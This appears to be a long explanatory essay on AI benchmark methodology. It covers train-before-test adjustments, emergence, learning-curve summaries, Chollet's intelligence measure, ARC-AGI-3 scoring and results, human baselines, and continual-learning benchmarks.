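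More computing power also raises scores, whatever a model has practised. To separate the two effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation (plus a term for random noise):

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

- *A* is accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right.
- *C* is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of text.
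- *c* is the point, on the same logarithmic scale, below which more computation makes no difference to the score. The max(0, …) keeps the first term at zero until log *C* passes *c*.
- α is how much accuracy rises with each further unit of log *C*.
- *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
- *N* is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

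If two models used the same amount of computation and only one is new, the equation predicts scores that differ by θ. It assumes, as a simplification, that the new model's lead is the same at every scale, but it still accounted for over 90% of the variation in accuracy.

Before any extra training, θ was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K, or about 7 and 19 points. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, going through it three times. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems with solutions. Afterwards the gap was about half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. (On MMLU, the half point was in the older models' favour.)

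The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose more than ten points from the level of random guessing. As with system A in the invented example, the newer models might have responded poorly to further training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this for MMLU by trying five learning rates (the size of the adjustments a model makes as it trains). They gave the newer models the rate that produced their best score and kept the older models on the standard settings. The newer models went from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead.

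### Making the gap appear on purpose

If practice explains the gap, giving practice to some models and not others should create one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left out the newer models and fine-tuned copies of the larger older ones for one pass over the practice data. They compared these copies with the untouched older models, then fine-tuned both groups.

| Comparison | Gap on MMLU (points) | Gap on GSM8K (points) |
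|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups after further fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The artificial gap is a little larger than the original one, which makes sense because every copy had practice, while some of the newer models may have had none. The experiment also shows that the method can undo an advantage whose cause is known.

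Their other check changed the tests. ARC Challenge consists of school-level questions and is unrelated to Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. HellaSwag tests common sense. The standard way to score both is the cloze method, in which the model isn't shown a list of options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable as its choice. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by 0.1 points on ARC Challenge and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither difference was significant.

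The researchers then rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with four lettered options, and the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Fine-tuning every model on the MMLU practice questions reduced the gaps to 1.4 and 0.9 points, even though those questions were not chosen to resemble ARC Challenge or HellaSwag. Conversely, when the researchers scored MMLU by the cloze method, the newer models' lead fell to under a point.

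The newer models' lead depends on the multiple-choice format and also appears on other tests that use it, so leaked MMLU questions are a poor explanation for the lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models are better at answering multiple-choice questions but don't necessarily know more.

It is harder to draw the same conclusion about GSM8K, because 600,000 worked problems teach more than a format, and a model that has already practised on such material really is better at arithmetic. The GSM8K result does show that older models could make up a 19-point deficit with about 200 million tokens of practice, a tiny amount compared with the trillions that most of these models were pretrained on.

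Fine-tuning with the same practice data closed the gap almost completely on two of five harder benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, and only partly on the other three. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the newer models' lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.4. The practice may not have been relevant enough, because MMLU-Pro questions have ten options and most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, the remaining gap was 1.6 points and not significant. The mismatch in options is a plausible explanation, but a real improvement in the newer models could also leave such a gap.

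### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models show no sign of it and larger ones do, so nobody could have predicted it from the small models' scores. MMLU scores follow this pattern, staying near 25% up to a certain amount of computation (*c* in the equation) and then climbing.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several stages of fine-tuning on the multiple-choice practice questions. They also measured how well a straight line, with no threshold, fitted the relation between accuracy and log *C*.

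| Practice questions | Computation at which MMLU scores start to rise (operations) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

Without practice, a model needed about as much computation as Pythia 6.9B to beat guessing. After practicing on 64,000 questions, it needed about as much as Pythia 410M, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters. The requirement fell similarly on GSM8K.

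An earlier explanation of emergence was that it comes from the choice of metric. Accuracy counts only correct answers, so steady progress towards them can look like a sudden jump. The Brier score reflects that progress because it uses the probability a model assigns to each option, but MMLU performance still rose sharply when the researchers used it. Performance rose more smoothly with the cloze method, even when measured by accuracy.

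A small model's score at the level of guessing is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested, since it may not have learned how to answer. To predict how larger models will perform, an evaluator can fine-tune a series of small ones and extrapolate from their scores. That forecast applies to larger models with the same fine-tuning, not to those models as released. The experiments covered only two benchmarks, and the threshold moved a long way but didn't disappear, so they don't show that every emergent ability has this explanation.

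### Train-before-test, step by step

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general procedure and tried it on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They call a model's performance after the shared training "model potential".

1. Choose a benchmark that comes with at least 1,000 training examples, and keep separate sets of examples for training, validation and the final test.
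2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of each model by going through the training set five times. Do this separately at each of three learning rates.
3. Score the resulting versions on the validation set and keep the best one.
4. Score that version on the test set, with no worked examples in the prompt.
5. Rank the models, then go back to the original models for the next benchmark.

The preparation produced 1,464 selected models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. Every model got the same data and the same number of attempts to find a good learning rate, though the final rates could differ. To save memory, the researchers trained a small set of added weights. When a model didn't improve, which happened mostly with very small models, they kept its original score.

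They used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models. τ is the share of all model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Zhang and colleagues found a mean τ of 0.52 when they tested the models as released and 0.76 after equal training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks went from agreeing on 76% of pairs of models to 88% on average, halving the disagreements. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The question-answering test NQ-Open had been an outlier, but its mean τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

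Agreement between benchmarks is useful, but it doesn't establish validity, since benchmarks could also agree because they share a flaw. Much of the agreement here comes from differences in model size. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test will rank the largest above the smallest. When Zhang and colleagues compared models of similar size, the improvement was often much smaller.

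| Parameters | Mean τ, models as released | Mean τ after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

They expected this, because potential mostly follows a single factor that rises with pretraining compute, and comparing models of one size removes most of the differences in that factor. But a buyer's hardware often limits the size of model they can use, so they have to choose between similar models. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still disagree about which model is better in about 36% of pairs after equal training, so a ranking from one benchmark is a weak guide to the ranking on another.

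The procedure also takes a lot of computing time. In the 2025 study, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics chips and testing took about 400. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators will need fewer benchmarks if the rankings agree. That seems fair for models of very different sizes but less so for models of the same size.

### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training data, and the choice of a substitute can greatly affect the results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four data sets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on which data set they used. A figure for a model's potential therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the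 training data.

Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves, without the answer key. In the first stage, the model practises on a single question with a known answer and earns a reward for each correct attempt, which teaches it the format. In the second stage, it answers each test question 32 times. The most common answer counts as correct, whether or not it is, and each attempt that matches it earns a reward. Changing the single starting question moved the MATH500 score by less than a point.

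To see whether practising on test questions inflated the scores, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

The first stage matters when the format is unfamiliar. On a medical diagnosis test, one model that skipped this stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because it was rewarded for consistent answers, whether or not they were correct.

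Wang and Heckel then compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by about 27 points on average. After all the models had gone through the two stages, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. But the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from the output of a stronger model (a method called distillation), kept their advantage.

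A Llama model showed the same pattern. On MATH500, its base version went from 0.6% to 40.5% after the two stages, while a fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The score of 0.6% was a bad measure of what the base model could do with a little help. The two sets of scores are not fully comparable, however, because the earlier ones come from the original papers, which may have used different prompts and limits on the length of answers.

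Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task. But their second stage is reinforcement learning on maths problems, much like the training several of the fine-tuned versions had received. The base model may have caught up because it got a lighter version of the same training. The use of majority voting supports their reading, because it gives the model no outside information about which answers are right, so most of what the model used must already have been there. Either way, the 27 points are poor evidence that the fine-tuned versions have an ability the base model couldn't quickly match.

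The method is faster than ordinary fine-tuning. For one small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as testing the model as released, while fine-tuning took 32 times as long. It doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where agreement between attempts is a poor guide to correctness, and Wang and Heckel have not tried it on agents.

### Whether fine-tuning erases real differences

If models score equally after equal training, they may have been equally good all along, or the training may have hidden a real difference between them.

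Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of the second in *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*. They fine-tuned 27 small models, each with 16 million parameters, on a set of language tasks called GLUE. The models had differed widely in how well they predicted unseen text, but their GLUE scores all lay between 50.0 and 53.1. The model that had been by far the best at predicting text scored 51.9, and 20 of the other 26 beat it. Five models that started from random weights, with no pretraining, scored between 50.9 and 52.6.

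At that size, fine-tuning supplied almost everything GLUE measured, so the scores were no guide to pretraining. With the larger models in the 2025 study, computation still explained about 99% of the variation in MMLU scores after fine-tuning, so the differences between weak and strong models had survived. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking on that measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (a mean τ of 0.78). They would not have agreed so well if fine-tuning had wiped out the differences between models. For models already trained as assistants, τ was only 0.51, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to assistant training making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

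This is good evidence that differences of scale survive. Smaller differences, such as those between two good models of the same size, are less certain to survive.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say their causal claim, that practice explains the newer models' lead, holds only if fine-tuning a finished model works in roughly the same way as mixing practice into its pretraining. The benefit of practice also has to level off, and every model has to reach that point, because otherwise the models that had practised earlier would still be ahead.

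To test the first assumption, the researchers trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by their compute and GSM8K scores. It was right about 74% of the time before the older models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples and about 53% afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their support for the second assumption is weaker. They point out that the older models caught up, but this would also happen if fine-tuning erased real differences.

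They also estimated the part of the newer models' lead that practice could not explain. For GSM8K the estimate was zero, but its standard error was 3.2 points, so the data would still be consistent with a real lead of about six points. The MMLU estimate is much more precise, with a standard error of 0.9 points. They say they find no evidence of any other cause, and the GSM8K figures would not support a much stronger claim.

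Equal fine-tuning can also be unfair to particular models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that very long pretraining can make a model respond worse to later training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had a similar problem with the Qwen 2 models and four others, all from the newer group. The accuracy of these models fell after fine-tuning at the standard learning rate, so they were given a lower one. That was sensible, but it shows that using identical settings does not always treat models equally.

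An evaluator can test whether fine-tuning has erased the differences between models by including some whose ranking is already known, such as a small and a large model from one family, along with one that has had no pretraining. If the untrained model scores about as well as the rest, the scores reflect only the fine-tuning and the comparison is useless.

### Buyers, larger models and closed models

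Model potential matters little to a buyer who will use a model without fine-tuning it, since any practice the model has had is part of what the buyer is paying for. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang recommends potential as a measure for people who build models or plan to fine-tune one. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard of model potential, is for people who will fine-tune a model on their own data.

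Equal practice also does not fix contamination, because a model that has memorised test answers will probably still remember them after practising. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one recent base model could write out 80% of GSM8K's test problems with their answers.

The biggest practical obstacle is access. Fine-tuning requires a model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service, and many of the most capable models are closed. The 2025 study tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues stopped at 14 billion because of the cost, and Wang and Heckel's main comparison used models of 1.5 and 7 billion. None of them tested a closed model. Zhang and colleagues blame providers for making fine-tuning difficult. They may be right, but that doesn't help someone who has to evaluate a closed model now.

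Evaluators can prepare a closed model without access to its weights by putting worked examples in the prompt, though this is a weaker form of preparation than fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues used five examples instead of fine-tuning, the mean τ rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. The effect on the largest closed models is untested.

Another option is to change the task and see how far the score falls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports such a test on 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Familiarity with the originals could explain these drops, but the altered tasks may also have been harder. The comparison also doesn't estimate how the models would rank after equal practice.

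Even where train-before-test is possible, it fixes the amount of practice in advance. The older models caught up on GSM8K after 600,000 worked problems, but that result can't show which of the 56 models would have learned the most from the first 600.

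## Measuring how quickly a system learns a new task

Two systems can reach the same performance after very different amounts of practice. To find out which learns faster, an evaluator has to record each system's learning curve, the plot of its performance against practice. Researchers call a system sample-efficient if it needs little practice.

### Three summaries of a learning curve

A results table usually has room for one number per system, so researchers summarise the curve in one of three ways.

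- *Score after a fixed amount of practice* is the height of the curve at a chosen point.
- *Practice needed to reach a fixed score* is how long the curve takes to reach a chosen height.
- *Area under the curve*, divided by the length of the practice, is the average score along the way.

If two curves cross, these summaries can rank the systems differently. In this invented example, system C improves quickly and then levels off, while system D starts slowly and ends much higher. The scores are percentages.

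| Attempts so far | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 10 | 40 | 50 | 54 | 56 | 57 |
| System D | 0 | 10 | 35 | 65 | 85 | 90 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the following summaries.

| Summary | System C | System D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 20 attempts | 50 | 35 | C |
| Score after 40 attempts | 56 | 85 | D |
| Attempts needed to reach 50% | 20 | 25 | C |
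| Attempts needed to reach 75% | Not within 50 | 35 | D |
| Average score over 40 attempts | 44 | 38 | C |
| Average score over 50 attempts | 47 | 48 | D |

D overtakes C after about 26 attempts, so the winner depends on when the tester stops. Even the system with the better average changes if the test runs for ten more attempts. Anyone who has seen both curves can find a summary that favours either system, so evaluators should choose the measure and the length of the test beforehand and publish the whole curve.

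All three summaries also mix learning with what the system already knew. A system that scored 50 from start to finish would need no practice to reach 50%, and its average over 50 attempts would be higher than C's or D's, although it had learned nothing. Subtracting the starting score would fix that case, but it would penalise a system that starts high and has little room to improve.

The amount of practice a system needs to reach a target can vary a lot from run to run. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) had a language model play one ARC-AGI-3 game while building a program that predicted the game's behaviour, and counted the actions it took to clear the first three levels. Five runs with lasting written notes about the game took between 169 and 277 actions, and five runs without them took between 249 and 756. The notes halved the mean, from 438 to 217, but cut the median by only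 about a fifth, from 289 to 227, because two very slow runs without notes account for most of the difference in means.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet tried to separate learning from prior knowledge in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced ARC-AGI-1. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation required.

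In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *w* · θ · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*Pr* + *E*) ].

The sum runs over the possible courses of practice *C* that bring the system to a required skill level θ. *p*(*C*) is the probability of each course, and *w* is the value the evaluator places on the task. The other terms come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. *H* is the length of the shortest program that performs the task at level θ.

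- *Pr*, prior knowledge, is the fraction of *H* that the system's starting state already supplies.
- *E*, experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, as a fraction of *H*.
- *GD*, generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of *H* that is still missing after combining the system's starting state with the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly. If the test only repeats the practice, *GD* is close to 0.

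Suppose, again with invented figures, that two systems reach the same skill level after the same number of moves. The first had most of the solution built in, with *Pr* = 0.6, *E* = 0.1 and *GD* = 0.3, so its fraction is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The second had little built in, with *Pr* = 0.1, *E* = 0.3 and *GD* = 0.6, so its fraction is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. By Chollet's formula, the second system is over three times as efficient on this task, although the two are equal when measured by number of moves.

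Nobody can compute the formula directly. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so *H* is unknown for any interesting task. Calculating *Pr* for a language model would also require working out how much of the solution its billions of parameters already contain. The evaluator has to choose *w*, *p*(*C*) and the range of tasks.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* keeps Chollet's idea but replaces his formula with action efficiency, the number of actions a system takes to complete an environment it meets for the first time. An efficient learner might also use less time or computation, or take fewer risks. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that reducing these to one count is an "opinionated" choice.

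The designers use actions as a proxy for experience. They try to limit how much prior knowledge helps, rather than measuring it. The games rely only on basic ideas such as simple geometry, gravity, and the facts that objects persist and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". The designers rely on the games' novelty in place of a measure of generalisation difficulty, and human results give a rough idea of how hard each level is.

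The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but no instructions explain the controls or the rules. Nothing changes between its actions, so quick reactions don't matter. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover every yellow target. The third level adds a mirror line that the player can move.

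Every environment has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers aimed to reject levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, because some games in an earlier trial had been too easy to solve by random search.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes that trial and plots the level reached against the actions used, as a stepped learning curve. The winning program, StochasticGoose, spent nearly 350 actions on one game without any result, then worked out which parts of the screen responded to clicks and began to advance. The results also show how much efficiency can affect a ranking. Blind Squirrel completed 13 levels in about 109,000 actions and scored 6.71%, while Fluxonian completed only five in about 12,000 and scored 8.04%.

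The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, set the human baseline by testing nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each environment. None had played it before, and each had one attempt. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. When an even number of people complete a level, the Foundation uses the higher of the middle two counts, so the third-lowest count is the baseline whether four or five people finish.

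### The score, step by step

If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI used, the level score is

min[(*h*/*a*)², 1.15].

An unfinished level scores 0. Each environment's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. This score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final result, called relative human action efficiency (RHAE), is the mean of all the environment scores.

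Take an environment with five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 5.5 |

The environment score is 5.5/15, or 37%, although the AI completed 80% of the levels. A plain average of *h*/*a*, with 0 for the unfinished level, would be 60%. Squaring each ratio lowers the average to 50%, and weighting the levels lowers it to 37%. The designers squared the ratios because otherwise an AI that used twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks. They weighted later levels more heavily because an AI can pass an early level by luck.

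The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* differs from the one above because it limits *h*/*a* to 1.15 before squaring. This would allow a level score of 1.15², or 1.32, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares first and then limits the score to 1.15. Courtis and colleagues reproduced 1,296 level scores from the public scorecards of five systems by squaring first, so 1.15 is the true maximum. In the example, if the AI had finished level 3 in 15 actions, the AI's score for the environment would be 40% by squaring first and 43% by the printed formula.

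The limit also means that an AI gets no further credit for saving actions once it uses about 7% fewer than the baseline. But a bonus on one level can make up for a shortfall on another. If the AI scored 115% on each of the first four levels, it could take 59 actions on the last one, where the baseline is 50, and still score 100% overall. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that a score of 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level. That was true under the old limit of 100% per level but isn't under the new one.

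To save money, the organisers stop a run once the AI has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. They consider the effect on the score negligible, because a level finished at that pace would score only 4%. But stopping the run also keeps the AI from trying the later levels, which carry more weight. When Han and colleagues raised the limits on actions and time for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, its score rose from 47% to 52%.

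Results from different months may also use different scoring rules. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart*, the scoring software added squaring and level weights in March 2026 and the 115% limit in April. The baseline also changed in April, from the second-best person to the median. Courtis and colleagues left two systems out of their main comparison because those systems' scorecards used the old limit and older versions of 15 games.

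### Results from March to December 2026

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The March figure was the best score among four leading models at the launch, and the later figures are from ARC Prize's *Results*. All are for private environments, but they don't all come from the same harness. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September used a simpler one.

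It's hard to tell from the March scores how much the models could do. In a game with six levels, the first carries 1/21 of the weight. A model would score about 0.5% if it finished only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as a person. It would also score about 0.5% if it finished the first level at human pace in one game out of ten and completed nothing in the others.

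By September, ARC Prize had found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Most of that lead doesn't show in its score, because once a system uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, using even fewer earns no extra credit.

Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. For the strongest models, counting completed levels would therefore have led to much the same conclusions as the efficiency score. The organisers had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, with AI needing much more exploration even when it solved a game.

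Other models are still far behind. In early November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the annual competition with 72.56%, though entrants prepare specifically for the benchmark.

### Thinking that nobody counts

Between two actions, an AI can reason for hours, simulate the game or search through thousands of plans without adding to its action count. Courtis and colleagues' system spent 174 hours building programs over 25 games, or about seven hours a game. People who solved a game took a median of 8.1 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $340 each. The organisers paid people about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

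Counting actions is still the right measure for some purposes. When a robot could break something or each laboratory trial uses up materials, the system needs to learn from few actions, even if that takes a lot of computing time. A customer who pays for computing time cares more about keeping that time short. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run next to its score, so readers can weigh the two.

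Not counting thinking is a bigger problem for the comparison with people. Participants had no scratch pad and no way to run code, and after 20 minutes the organisers prompted them to finish. They earned money for solving games but not for using fewer actions, so they had more reason to try things than to stop and think. With a notebook and more time, many would probably have needed fewer actions.

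### Knowledge from before the test

An action count doesn't separate what a system learns during the test from what it already knew, which may include practice on similar games. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on the kinds of skill the games require. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. This suggests a narrower improvement than its record ARC-AGI-3 score implied, but it is only one result.

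The problem is worse on the public games. Opus 5, using Han and colleagues' harness, completed all 25 in 7,302 actions, against a human baseline of 17,135. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the games may have been in the model's training data, because it was released after the games were.

Even on games unlike any the model had practised, the result would reflect both the model and everything it had learned before, so *Pr*, in Chollet's terms, would remain unmeasured.

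### Which humans set the baseline

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the environments and that the leading AI systems as of March scored below 1%. These two figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two people finished each environment, and the designers revised or dropped any environment that did not meet this standard. The AI systems' figure is an average efficiency score.

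Individual people did much worse than 100% suggests. ARC Prize released records of 342 human plays of the 25 public games, and people solved the whole game in only 145 of those plays (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The baseline for each level excludes people who failed it, whereas an AI that fails gets 0.

In a forum critique, momom2 calls the launch comparison "basically p-hacking" and estimates from published graphs that the average person would score roughly 40% to 80%. The accusation seems too harsh, because the scoring rules are public, but the comparison did make people look more uniformly successful than they were. momom2 also objects that squaring makes the score informative mainly near human level. The March results support this objection, since a model could make real progress on early levels and still score under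 1%.

The baseline is noisy too. In two of the public games, only two people finished the last level, so under the median rule the slower person's result is the baseline for that level. Different volunteers, or the same ones rewarded for efficiency, could have produced quite different results.

Some of this counts in favour of the later models. The people who completed a level were more capable than those who tried it, at least on the hard levels, so beating their median is harder than beating the typical participant. GPT-6 Astra beat that median on nearly every level. A somewhat different panel would be unlikely to reverse such a one-sided result, although stronger incentives to save actions might narrow the model's lead.

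### The Foundation's view of saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The Foundation said at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that anyone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It kept that position after GPT-6 Astra's result, but called the model a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, because the model could work out the causes and goals in an unfamiliar game without instructions. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings, whereas in most real work the same action doesn't always have the same effect and there is no signal that the task is complete.

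That reading is reasonable, but the near-perfect scores support it only for short, self-contained games. The difference between 97.72% and 100% is also a poor guide to which model learns faster, because the score reflects little of any lead a model has over people. Raw action counts on the same levels would be more useful for that comparison.

Even those counts would measure learning only within a single game. Players can use what they learned on level 1 when they reach level 6, but the score doesn't measure whether a system that has finished 50 games explores the next one more efficiently.

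## Measuring whether a system improves from one task to the next

Most benchmarks can't show whether experience on earlier tasks helps with later ones, because testers reset the system after every item. Resetting keeps items from affecting each other, so testers can run them in any order or all at once, repeat one that crashed and average the results. The reset makes no difference to a stateless system, which carries nothing from one item to the next.

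A stateful system can carry experience from one task to the next, but a benchmark that resets it between tasks can't measure whether it improves. Suppose an assistant spends its first week learning where a company keeps its records and then works twice as fast. On such a benchmark, it would score the same as an assistant that starts from nothing every morning. *AgentStream* (2026) reports that most agent benchmarks still test each task in isolation. The few that use a stream of tasks draw them all from a single benchmark, so they can't show whether experience with one kind of work helps or harms performance on another.

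### Transfer, retention, forgetting and interference

Continual learning means improving over a series of tasks while keeping what is useful from the earlier ones. Suppose a system practises task X and then task Y, and a tester scores it on both tasks at each stage. The scores are invented.

| Stage | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before any practice | 20 | 20 |
| After practising X | 80 | 35 |
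| After also practising Y | 65 | 85 |

- *Transfer* is the effect of practice on one task on the score for another. Practising X raised the score on Y by 15 points.
- *Retention* is how much of an earlier improvement remains. Practice raised the score on X by 60 points, and 45 of them survived.
- *Forgetting* is the part that the system lost, here 15 points.
- *Interference* means that learning one thing disturbs another. It is a possible cause of the forgetting.

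To check for interference, the tester needs a copy of the system that stops after practising X and takes the X test again at the end. If the copy still scores 80, practice on Y probably caused the loss. Practising X can also interfere with learning Y. If a fresh system reached 90 on Y after the same practice on Y alone, practising X would have lowered the final Y score by 5 points, despite the head start.

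*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces research on catastrophic forgetting back to 1989. That research studied networks whose weights change as they learn, but most systems in this section keep their weights fixed and learn by saving notes or past attempts. These systems can still forget when old notes no longer fit in the context, and a note can interfere with later work if the system applies it where it no longer holds.

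### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench in June 2026. It has 301 items in six series, each from a different domain.

| Series | Items | What a system can learn | What changes partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active |
| Software repair | 19 bug reports | Where a project keeps its code and tests | A second project replaces the first |
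| Disease forecasting | 20 sets of patient data | Which traits predict survival | Each of five studies codes its data differently |
| Database queries | 40 questions | How the tables store information | A migration renames and reformats some of them |
| Poker | 120 hands | An opponent's fixed habits | The opponent |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts | How demand grows for different products | Which store's records the system can see |

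A series has to meet three criteria.

- *Headroom*: systems must start well below the maximum score, and they must not be able to know the hidden structure from their training.
- *Shared structure*: the items must have something in common that a system can discover and reuse.
- *A way to learn*: earlier items must produce information, such as an error message or a failed test, that helps with later ones.

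In the database series, the system answers questions about Amazon product reviews without a description of the tables. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns

*r* = 1 − (queries used)/15,

and a wrong answer earns 0. The eighth question asks how many electronics purchases are verified. A system that remembers the right table and column needs one query and earns 0.93. One that starts afresh might need three and earn 0.80.

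After question 20, the database changes. For example, Electronics gets a second column with updated prices, but the old column stays. A query that worked before the change still runs but returns an outdated price, so a system that relies too heavily on its notes will get the answer wrong.

Asawa and colleagues argue that their criteria rule out building such a series from existing benchmark items. That seems too strong, since their own software series uses bug reports from SWE-bench, an existing collection. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) groups 109 tasks from four existing benchmarks by shared environment, such as one database or one code project. A small model succeeded on 28.8% of the tasks without memory and 49.4% when it kept past attempts in its context. Existing items can evidently work if they share something worth learning.

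### Calculating the gain

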